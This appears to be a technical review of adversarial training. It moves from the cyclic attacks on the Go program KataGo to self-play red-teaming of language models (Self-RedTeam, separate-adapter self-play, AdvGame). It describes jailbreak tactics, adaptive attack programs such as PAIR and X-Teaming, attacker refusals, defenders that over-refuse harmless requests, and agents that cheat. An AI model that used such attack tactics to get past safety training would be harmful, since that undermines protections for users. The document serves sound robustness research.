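KataGo's developers were the first to try a fix. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks trained this way. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

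Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. One new adversary led KataGo to give away two stones, without using a ring, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from recapturing. Another used a new variant of the cyclic attack. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, which cut the new cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in most games even at 65,536 visits.

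Their second defence was longer and closer to the attack-and-defence training of language models. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each defence phase, 18% of the games were against a frozen copy of the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve KataGo's general strength. With 256 visits per move, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against.

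The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, so it might struggle to recognise a ring that spans the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

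| Defence | New adversary | Defender's search (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Adversarial positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
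| | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round contest, a defender using at least 16 visits could usually still beat every earlier adversary, because its training data included games from all the previous rounds. The contest therefore did not cycle as alternating best responses do in the disguise game. But the defender lost to variants it had not yet trained against, even though human players found them no harder to defend against than the old ones, so it had not learned a general rule about rings.

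Nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to attack. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096. The only adversary that did well at very high search had trained through the whole series, using 26% as much computing as the defender. An attacker with only the finished program would probably have needed more computing than the first attack suggests.

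More rounds might have helped further, but the attack phases took 18 times as much computing as the defence phases, so finding weaknesses with less computing would be very useful. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations in which trained agents fail and does not need to train an adversary. Nobody has yet shown that it can supply enough different Go attacks to close this gap.

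The adversary's 78% win rate against the transformer is weak evidence about how much compute it would take to attack a fully trained one. The transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the original cyclic adversary, the starting point for this attack, had already used about four times as much. The result is better evidence about the cause of the weakness, since a program without a convolutional network, trained only on its own games, had it too. Even the original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

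### What causes the blind spot

In a comment on the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author argued that the ring itself causes the error. KataGo judges similar fights correctly when there is no large ring, and in many positions editing the board to break the ring corrects the misjudgement. The network seems to have learned a way to judge a group's safety that works on ordinary shapes but fails on rings. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he added that the other vulnerable programs share this fault and differ mainly in how easily an opponent can trigger it.

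Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible for the weakness, because an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may discourage exploration. A copy of KataGo would overrate the ring too. When the copy played the side that could capture the ring, it would wrongly estimate that it was losing and would tend to avoid such positions, so training would rarely produce the evidence that could correct the error. Wu's random noise can uncover a single surprising move, but a cyclic attack takes many moves to prepare.

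Self-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two networks for the full-size board that were trained on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play, then tested on 24 games from the cyclic adversary. The convolutional network had an attack probability of 70.44%, so a network can acquire the weakness without self-play, perhaps because large rings are rare in human games as well. Mixing transformer layers into the network reduced the figure to 23.91%. But Ju and colleagues tested a fixed set of games and did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's history shows that resisting a known attack is easier than resisting a new one.

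### Objections to the Go results

The researchers found the attack under conditions that favored the adversary. It could query KataGo's network throughout training, and KataGo could not change its play after a loss, as a human opponent would. Using the attack does not require access to the network, however, since Pelrine and others won games without it. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the defender keep learning during deployment, so that the attacker no longer faces a fixed opponent, but they did not test this.

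Ordinary self-play also doesn't train for the worst case. KataGo's training rewards wins against KataGo, and nobody designed it to withstand an opponent that plays badly in a carefully chosen way. This objection applies more to the first paper than to the second, whose programs were trained for robustness and still fell short. Neither paper tested the methods that game theory recommends, such as policy-space response oracles or the regularised learning used to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. The Go experiments are therefore evidence against plain self-play and against a limited number of attack-and-defence rounds, but not against those methods.

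Go is also only one game, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should favour the defender in several ways. An adversary has only a few hundred legal moves each turn, and a Go program does not have to give up ordinary strength to become robust. In games where players partly share interests, an adversary can also hurt its partner by wrecking the task for both of them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that several standard adversarial methods fail in training because of such sabotage. Its method requires the adversary to play in a way that would be optimal with some possible partner. In tests that included a cooperative cooking game, this produced attacks that exposed real weaknesses. Go needs no such constraint, because an adversary can make KataGo lose only by winning the game itself.

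The win rates are also several years old. The cyclic attack first beat a network from 2022, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has had further releases since then. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that cheat, uses version 1.18.2 as an opponent in Go positions that favour the agent, but it does not test the cyclic attack. Neither the win rates nor *CheatBench* can therefore establish how vulnerable the current program is.

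### What carries over to language models

KataGo shows that high average strength does not limit a system's worst-case loss. It was far stronger than any human player and had learned from millions of games against an opponent with exactly opposite interests, yet it lost almost every game to a much weaker player. A language-model defender that resists its training attacker 95% of the time is in the same position as KataGo at the end of a defence phase. Measuring how much of that resistance is general requires training a new attacker against the finished defender.

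The Go figures do not predict how often a language model would fail, or how many resources an attack on one would take. Attackers can send a language model almost any text, which suggests that robustness will be harder to achieve than in Go. However, the model can also refuse to answer, and Go has no equivalent move. Go also provides no evidence about collusion, because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

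## Self-RedTeam: one language model as both attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains one language model both to write attacks and to resist them, whereas in self-play Go both copies of the program have the same task. Liu and colleagues used one model partly because a second would have roughly doubled the memory needed for training, and partly to find out whether a model could expose and correct its own blind spots without an outside adversary. The Go results give reason to doubt that it can, since a program and its copy tend to share blind spots.

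### Seeds, hidden reasoning and rewards

The seeds are 26,000 plain requests from the public WildJailbreak dataset, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. A quarter of the defender's requests are therefore plain and harmless, whatever the attacker does.

The attacker and the defender each write private reasoning and then a public answer. The opponent and the judge receive only the answer, so the attacker can plan how to disguise its attack without revealing the plan.

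The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. Its labels determine two competitive rewards. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The attacker receives the negative of both rewards. If both amounts are 1, the defender's rewards are as follows:

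| Judge's label for the request | Defender's reply | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The format and intent bonuses are added to these. The attacker earns the intent bonus if the judge gives the rewritten request the same label as the seed.

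These rules limit how well the attacker can learn to disguise a harmful request. If it hides the request so well that WildGuard labels it harmless, the attacker loses its reward for preserving the seed's intent, and the defender's refusal earns 0, the same as a harmful reply. Training therefore gives the defender no incentive to refuse attacks that WildGuard cannot recognise.

### Learning both roles with the same weights

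The training program standardises the advantages of each role separately, by subtracting that role's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found this step critical for learning both roles in one model. To see why, suppose a win gets a reward of 1, a loss gets −1, and the defender wins 80% of the time. If the program pooled the two roles, the mean would be 0, so most defences would count as better than expected and most attacks as worse. When each role is standardised separately, a successful attack has an advantage of +2 and a failed one only −0.5, so the rare success has a large effect on how the attacker writes.

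The judge labels only harm and refusal, so the game doesn't reward good answers over poor ones. To protect the quality of ordinary conversation, Liu and colleagues add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example replies. They took 30,000 harmless prompts, had the original model write the answers and reasoning, and removed the few examples with harmful content or wrong refusals. The model trains on these examples and on the game in the same updates. A full run takes 200 steps and about two to four hours on four H200 GPUs.

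### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem about a simplified game. A reward model gives each prompt and reply a joint score r between −1 and 1. The defender receives r and the attacker receives −r. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores 0 on every prompt. Their Theorem 1 shows that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe.

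To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would give the defender a reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward would be −1. But a defender that refused everything would receive 0. The defender could therefore gain by changing only its own strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

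The conclusion covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because the attacker could switch to any of them. Designers want this coverage from a safety guarantee, and testing cannot provide it. However, the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the disguise game, where each side has only two strategies, training can circle the equilibrium forever. The guarantee also covers only safety as measured by the reward model.

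The proof also treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its replies at random. For example, a chemistry question might have a safe and useful answer worth 0.5. A defender that gives this answer 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time averages 0.35. If other prompts limit the defender's reward to 0, the attacker has no reason to send this one, so the defender has no reason to improve its reply. The pair can therefore be in equilibrium even though one in ten of the defender's replies to this question would be dangerous. For a model that samples its replies, the theorem guarantees only that the average reward on each prompt is not negative.

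### How well the theorem fits the game used in training

The theorem's zero-sum game excludes the format and intent rewards. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues propose treating these rewards as constraints on which policies each player may use. Both players must keep to the format, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The game is zero-sum within those limits, and they conclude that Theorem 1 applies "verbatim".

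The proof needs a small repair because it compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. The comparison can instead use a defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless ones, provided the model is capable of this. The conclusion then holds for the prompts that the constraints allow the attacker to send.

Training adds a reward for meeting the constraints instead of strictly enforcing them, which works like a penalty for breaking them. An infinitely large penalty would give the constrained game exactly, and a large finite one approximates it. Liu and colleagues take the defender's near-perfect harmlessness rate late in training as a sign that the penalties were strong enough. But that rate was measured against the defender's training partner, and KataGo also won almost every game against its training adversary before a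 new one beat it.

The extra rewards do not encourage collusion. Each depends only on the output of the player that receives it, so neither player can raise its own bonus by playing weakly against the other. The attacker's bonuses could still distract it from attacking, as the validity bonus did in the game with token attacks.

### Always refusing and the ideal defender

The theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness, so it allows both equilibria that La Malfa and colleagues found in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, one with a defender that always refuses and one with an ideal defender. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value, so these two give the defender the same payoff, 0, although the paper describes them as the lower and upper extremes of that payoff. The attacker sends only malicious prompts, on which no safe reply scores above 0, and both defenders score 0 on all of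 them. They differ only on prompts the attacker never sends, so neither earns a higher reward in training.

Self-RedTeam's training rewards rule out the equilibrium in which the defender always refuses. Such a defender earns less than it could on every harmless request. A quarter of all requests are plain harmless seeds that the attacker cannot change, so the defender could raise its reward by answering them.

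The table of rewards implies a stronger result than the theorem. At equilibrium, the defender must refuse every harmful request and harmlessly answer every harmless one, without the occasional dangerous reply that the theorem does not rule out. The best reply to any request earns the defender the same total, +2 in the example. This is the most the defender can earn, and an ideal defender could guarantee it, so it is the value of the competitive part of the game. If an equilibrium defender averaged less on any request, the attacker would switch to that request. The argument assumes a perfect judge, a model capable of ideal play and an attacker free to write any request of the same kind as its seed.

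La Malfa and colleagues' objection is therefore correct about the theorem's game but does not apply to the rewards used in training. Those rewards have a different weakness, because an empty but harmless reply to a harmless request gets the same reward as a helpful one.

### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained five models: the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. They compared self-play with two simpler methods, defender-only training on a fixed set of requests and attacker-only training against a frozen defender.

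Four benchmarks tested Qwen2.5-14B on disguised requests. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak contain synthetic and collected jailbreaks, DAN contains prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules, and HarmBench contains attacks that other programs prepared in advance. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to a stronger model's, corrected for length.

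| Training | WildGuardTest attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | HarmBench attack success | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
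| Defender-only with fine-tuning | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with fine-tuning | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The last row is the full method. It beats defender-only training with fine-tuning on three of the four attack measures but does worse on DAN, 10.6% to 10.4%. It also answers slightly fewer harmless requests. Self-play without fine-tuning resists more attacks, but its AlpacaEval score falls from 36.9% to 21.0%.

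That fall probably comes from the reasoning format rather than from self-play. Defender-only training, which also uses the format, lowers the score almost as much, and self-play without hidden reasoning does not lower it at all. At this size, self-play without reasoning also resists more of the attacks in the table than the full method, with a similar AlpacaEval score. The researchers kept the reasoning because of the results on Llama models. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

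Whether self-play with fine-tuning beats defender-only training with fine-tuning depends on the benchmark. Self-play has lower attack success on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak for all five models. It does worse on DAN for four of the five, though sometimes by a fraction of a percentage point, and on the disguised HarmBench attacks for two. The two benchmarks with consistent gains are the closest to the training setup, since WildJailbreak supplied the seeds and WildGuardTest comes from the same project as the judge.

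The gains do not seem to come from exploiting the judge's quirks. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and kept the original evaluations, 8 of 11 safety measures improved further. Separate judges also scored the attacks described in the next section. This evidence does not show whether the training data resembles the tests too closely.

The choice of baseline also makes it unclear why self-play helped. As Liu and colleagues describe the data, the fixed training set contains only plain requests and the attacker supplies all the disguised ones, so the defender-only models seem to have had no practice with disguised requests. Self-play may have helped because its attacker kept adapting, or because any disguised requests are useful practice. It also gave the model 50% more training examples. Training a defender on rewrites from a frozen attacker would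 help separate these explanations, but the ablation does not include this comparison.

### Adaptive attacks and the variety of attacks

Liu and colleagues used three jailbreaking programs that, unlike fixed benchmarks, adapt to the defender by searching for prompts that work on the model under test. PAIR has a language model revise its prompt after each failed attempt. AutoDAN generates readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and X-Teaming plans a conversation that approaches the harmful request over several turns.

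| Model | PAIR, before and after | AutoDAN, before and after | X-Teaming, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Self-RedTeam lowered attack success in every case, so the defenders learned something that works against attackers they didn't face in training. But X-Teaming still succeeded on 66% of the harmful behaviours it tried, down from 76%, and it tried only 50, so the drop amounts to five behaviours. The table compares each defender only with the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the gain would also have come from training the defender alone. The test is also weaker than the one in Go, because these attack programs search for individual prompts and none of them trained a new attacker against the finished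 defender.

The evidence that co-training keeps attacks varied is stronger. Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from late in training for each method and had GPT-4o assign each one to one of 35 known tactics. In attacker-only training, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic, placing the request in a detailed story or context. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives rare tactics less weight, was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 in attacker-only training. An attacker can keep repeating a tactic that works against a frozen defender, but it has to find new ones when the defender learns to resist.

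The self-play attacker still used only a small part of the range of tactics. Five accounted for 99% of its attacks, and all five relied on milder wording, invented context, implication, moral justification or coded language. Liu and colleagues also report that the trained attacker's prompts had a perplexity of 24.7 under the original model, compared with 8.6 for the original model's own prompts. (Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text lower probability.) They take this as evidence of novel attacks, but a prompt can be unusual without being effective. For example, one trained attacker rewrote a history question about the Khmer Rouge to ask which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the Cambodian civil war.

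### What sharing weights does to the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues argue that shared weights prevent the attacker from putting real pressure on the defender. They call the result self-consistency, a term other researchers use for agreement among a model's own answers, which some methods reward in a solver. Their derivation has a gap, and closing it clarifies what sharing weights can and cannot do.

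The paper defines the defender's objective as its expected reward and the attacker's objective as the negative of that, with the same weights producing both the attack and the reply. The two objectives therefore have exactly opposite gradients. If training followed the full gradients of both, they would cancel and the model would never change.

The paper's equation (1) gives a different sum:

E[r(∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x))]

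This expression is correct only if each role's gradient covers only that role's own tokens. The defender's part is g_D = E[r ∇ log π(y | x)], which changes how the model replies, and the attacker's part is g_A = −E[r ∇ log π(x)], which changes how it attacks. Self-RedTeam's training loss separates the roles in this way, as does the earlier method of Cheng and colleagues, which holds the defender fixed when it computes the attacker's gradient. Equation (1) therefore describes the algorithm, but it is not the gradient of the objectives the paper defines.

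The distinction matters for equation (2), which gives the effect of a defender update on the attacker as the inner product of ∇J_A and ∇J_D. With the full gradients, that product is −‖∇J_D‖², which can never be positive. The equation then shows only that the attacker loses when the defender improves, as in any zero-sum game. With each role's own gradient, a defender step of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by approximately

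η(g_A · g_D − ‖g_D‖²)

The second term is ordinary competition, which would be present even if the roles had separate weights. The first term measures role interference, which is how an update meant for the defender changes the way the model writes attacks. If g_A and g_D point in opposite directions, this term is negative and the attacks become less effective.

In Self-RedTeam, both roles learn in the same step. Suppose that step is η(g_A + g_D), where g_A and g_D are the attacker's and defender's gradients. The attacker improves by about η(‖g_A‖² + g_A · g_D) against a frozen copy of the old defender, and the defender improves by about η(‖g_D‖² + g_A · g_D) against a frozen copy of the old attacker. The interference term, g_A · g_D, is the same in both, so it cancels when the new attacker meets the new defender. Interference can therefore weaken both roles without changing the success rate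 between them. The cancellation is exact only for small steps that weight both gradients equally, but it shows why training curves are a poor way to detect interference. Researchers have to test each role against an opponent from outside the run.

None of this shows that the gradients conflict. La Malfa and colleagues point out that after a failed attack, the update makes the attack less likely, so the model avoids prompts it already resists. But an attacker with its own weights would learn the same thing. They also argue that after a successful attack, one part of the update reinforces the prompt while another suppresses the reply. But the model writes the prompt under the attacker's instructions and the reply under the defender's, so a large enough model might keep the two changes separate.

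*Be Your Own Red Teamer* also trains one model in both roles but takes the opposite view of the shared weights. It claims that the two roles' opposing pulls on those weights force the model into a "sophisticated equilibrium" of creative attack and robust defence. The attack and defence rewards are complementary, so here too the full gradients would cancel if the two rewards had equal weight. Learning therefore depends on separating the roles' updates.

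There is one direct measurement of the conflict. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues computed the cosine between the two roles' gradients on the shared weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A cosine of −1 would mean exactly opposite updates, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. On malicious prompts it was −0.005, about one standard error below zero. A value this close to zero could easily be due to chance, although the researchers interpret the negative sign as a conflict. They also used attacker and defender adapters that had been trained separately, so the result may not match the conflict in a model whose shared weights had learned both roles.

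### Collusion or role interference

La Malfa and colleagues also discuss collusion, but Self-RedTeam's competitive rewards for the attacker and defender are exactly opposite, so the two roles can't both gain by colluding. An attacker weakened by interference loses more often.

Liu and colleagues sampled attacks from the second half of training and found that the Llama-3.1-8B attacker had refused to write 25.27% of them, compared with at most 0.11% for the three Qwen models. They suggest that Llama's strong tendency to refuse carried over to the attacker through the shared weights. The rate was 7.21% in the Llama version without safety training, which supports this explanation. In one pair of runs, the run with the refusing attacker also produced a defender that resisted more attacks and answered fewer harmless requests, so both roles may have moved towards refusal together.

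The refusing attacker is not colluding with the defender, though the transcript could look like cooperation because the defender gets an easy round. Collusion would persist because it was rewarded. A refusal contains no harmful request, so the attacker will normally lose both the contest and its reward for preserving a harmful seed's intent. The refusals come from the model's earlier safety training and persist despite the lost reward.

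The attacker's bonuses could also explain weak attacks. A plain rewrite that keeps the harmful intent obvious reliably earns the intent bonus, even if the defender refuses it. Such a token attack would not be collusion, because the defender has no part in earning the bonus. If this explanation is right, an attacker with separate weights would also produce weak attacks under the same rewards.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

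La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, keeps Self-RedTeam's game and judge but trains a separate adapter for each role and freezes the model's original weights. For each weight matrix it modifies, an adapter learns two much thinner matrices and adds their product to the frozen weights. The shorter dimension of these thin matrices is called the rank. At rank 32, an adapter for Qwen2.5-14B has about 250 million parameters, or 2% of the model. Because the two roles no longer update any of the same weights, the interference term disappears.

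The researchers measured each attacker's strength by having it rewrite 100 harmful requests and sending the results to the untrained base model. They then ran a cross-play test, in which each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. GPT-5.4 judged whether the replies gave substantial harmful help.

| Attacker | Target | Attack success, 3B | Attack success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Untrained model | 35% | 24% |
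| Self-RedTeam | Untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that Self-RedTeam's attackers are weak, because both attackers face the same target. With 100 requests, gaps of 17 and 15 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance, although each figure describes only one trained attacker. The adapter attackers also wrote much longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens at 3B versus 59 for Self-RedTeam, and they often hid the request in a setting such as research or wellness advice. At 14B, the lengths were nearly equal. Since both methods use the same kinds of reward, the bonuses alone cannot explain Self-RedTeam's shorter and more direct attacks.

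At 3B, part of the gap arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write an attack at all, according to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, which the paper prints in full. It instead produced instructions for improving a prompt, which the target could answer harmlessly. At 7B it usually wrote a coherent attack but disguised it poorly. The 7B results are therefore better evidence of a difference in skill. They also complicate the case for hidden reasoning, since the 7B adapter attacker wrote reasoning for only 19% of its attacks, compared with 99% for Self-RedTeam.

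The adapters also did better in cross-play, but La Malfa and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that Self-RedTeam's defender is "markedly more permissive". The two defenders faced different attackers, and the adapter attacker was already stronger against the untrained model. Compared with that model, the Self-RedTeam defender cut its opponent's success by about half at 3B and a quarter at 7B, while the adapter defender cut its own opponent's success by two thirds at 3B and a third at 7B. The difference in defence is therefore much smaller than the difference in the raw figures, and with 100 requests per test it could be chance.

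The safety benchmarks test both defenders on the same attacks. The HarmBench and WildJailbreak figures below are for disguised requests.

| Size | Training | WildGuardTest, disguised | WildGuardTest, plain | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 23.4% | 5.6% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 15.6% |
| 3B | Separate adapters | 12.2% | 1.9% | 72.1% | 32.0% | 8.8% |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 17.8% | 0.2% | 72.6% | 42.3% | 15.6% |
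| 7B | Separate adapters | 16.9% | 1.0% | 75.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 11.6% | 0.5% | 66.1% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| 14B | Separate adapters | 13.1% | 2.2% | 70.6% | 44.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters are clearly better at 3B and about level at 7B. At 14B, Self-RedTeam has lower attack success on all five measures except DAN. These results fit two explanations. A larger model may have enough capacity to keep the two roles apart, which would make interference mainly a problem for small models, or small adapters may limit what a larger model can learn. A stronger attacker also does not necessarily produce a stronger defender. At 7B, the adapter attacker was far more successful against the untrained model, but its defender was no better overall.

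The large gap at 3B depends partly on a weak baseline. La Malfa and colleagues measured 88.5% attack success on WildJailbreak for the 3B Self-RedTeam model, only about six points below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported 53.9%, a drop of about 33 points. The two evaluations evidently differ in some important way, so the two papers' figures cannot be compared directly.

Separate adapters have a clearer advantage in preserving the general ability of small models. Across five reasoning benchmarks, the 3B model's average accuracy was 74.5% before training, 67.1% after Self-RedTeam and 73.8% with the adapters. At 14B, all three versions scored about the same.

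Training the adapters was sometimes unstable. At 7B, a rank-32 adapter performed reasonably after 50 steps, but by step 100 it had collapsed and answered only 3.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. La Malfa and colleagues report that a collapsed model typically writes a string of exclamation marks. They used a rank-16 adapter for the main comparison at 7B. They trained several versions at each size and report one in the main results, so those results are a better guide to what the method can achieve with tuning than to what a single run would produce.

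The adapters train far fewer weights than Self-RedTeam and use different learning rates. A direct test of interference would compare two adapters with a single adapter of the same total size that learns both roles, with everything else the same. AdvGame also compares its method, which uses separate attacker and defender models, with Self-RedTeam, but the two methods differ in their rewards as well as their weights.

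## AdvGame: separate attacker and defender models with rewards that are not opposites

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, presented at ICML 2026, Paulus and colleagues at Meta drop the shared weights and opposite rewards of Self-RedTeam. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and the defender as separate models that learn at the same time. They argue that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is unsafe to use as a defender. They also expect shared weights to cause role interference and make the attacks less varied.

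### The gibberish problem

When the two models' rewards are opposites, the attacker gains from anything that lowers the defender's score. The defender is supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. A nonsense reply does neither, so the attacker is rewarded for provoking one. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Training may then settle far from a useful equilibrium, leaving the defender with little practice at recognising disguised harmful requests.

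Self-RedTeam's rewards have a mild version of the problem. Its judge would probably label a nonsense reply to a harmful request as harmless but not a refusal. If both reward amounts are 1, the attacker would get 0 for that reply, compared with −2 for a proper refusal.

### The rewards for a harmful and a harmless seed

For the harmful seed in the first Self-RedTeam example, a request for a program that deletes government files, AdvGame rewards the defender for deflection, which means engaging with the topic without providing what was requested. The defender might explain how agencies back up their records. The judge is instructed to give a good deflection 8 to 10 points, a plain refusal 3 to 5, and a full answer or an unreadable reply 0 to 2. For the harmless seed, a request for a program that reads public files, AdvGame rewards the defender for complying.

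The attacker, by contrast, earns reward when the defender complies with the harmful seed or deflects the harmless one, so it succeeds by making the defender mistake one category for the other. The scores below are illustrative.

| Seed | Defender's reply | Defender's score | Attacker's score in AdvGame | Attacker's score with opposite rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | Working program | 0 | 10 | 0 |
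| Deletes files | Good deflection | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Deletes files | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads public files | Working program | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Reads public files | Deflection | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Reads public files | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With opposite rewards, gibberish is worth as much to the attacker as a real success. In AdvGame it is worth nothing to either player.

The attacker could still exploit the reward by changing the request. If it turned a harmless seed into a real request for malware, the defender would correctly deflect it and the attacker would be rewarded. A faithfulness judge therefore checks whether each rewritten prompt keeps the meaning of its seed. An unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one, and the defender does not train on its replies to unfaithful prompts.

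The sum of the two rewards varies, so the design fails the reward-sum test. Readable replies raise the sum, which is what the designers want. Replies that half answer a harmful request might also raise it. The judge is instructed to give 6 or 7 points for deflection to a reply that leaks minor operational details, and the same reply could earn some credit for compliance, so both models could gain. The low success rates of attacks on the trained defenders suggest that such replies were not common, since a different judge, GPT-4o, assessed whether the defenders' replies were harmful.

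### Learning from comparisons

For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt. The judge, a larger language model, picks the better of the two replies to each prompt. It then compares the two winning replies to decide which prompt was the better attack. Because this comparison uses only the winning replies, the attacker learns against a slightly stronger defender than the current one.

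Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two replies than at giving each one an accurate score. The models learn from the results through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. For a prompt x with winning reply y_w and losing reply y_l, the defender's loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

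where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β, set to 0.1, is the strength of the KL penalty. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the winner's log-probability by 10 more than the loser's. The loss falls to 0.31, and the pair's effect on the weights falls by nearly half. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies.

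### Sampling from averaged weights

AdvGame generates the training prompts and replies with running averages of the attacker's and defender's weights, rather than with the newest weights. These averaged models are also the final attacker and defender. The paper gives a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that each step keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the new weights, so the influence of any one version halves about every 14 steps. The paper's formula applies the 0.95 to the new weights instead, but that would leave almost no averaging, which is hard to reconcile with how much averaging matters in the experiments.

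DPO can learn from slightly outdated replies because it needs only a pair of replies and a label for the better one. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt, and it depends more on fresh samples. When Paulus and colleagues used averaged weights in a GRPO version of AdvGame, attack success on HarmBench rose from 14.9% to 33.6%.

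### Does the game have a unique equilibrium?

Paulus and colleagues claim that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They first treat the defender's problem as a separate one for each prompt. With a KL penalty, each of these has a single solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

where R is the defender's reward. With the defender fixed at π*, the attacker's problem has a single solution of the same form.

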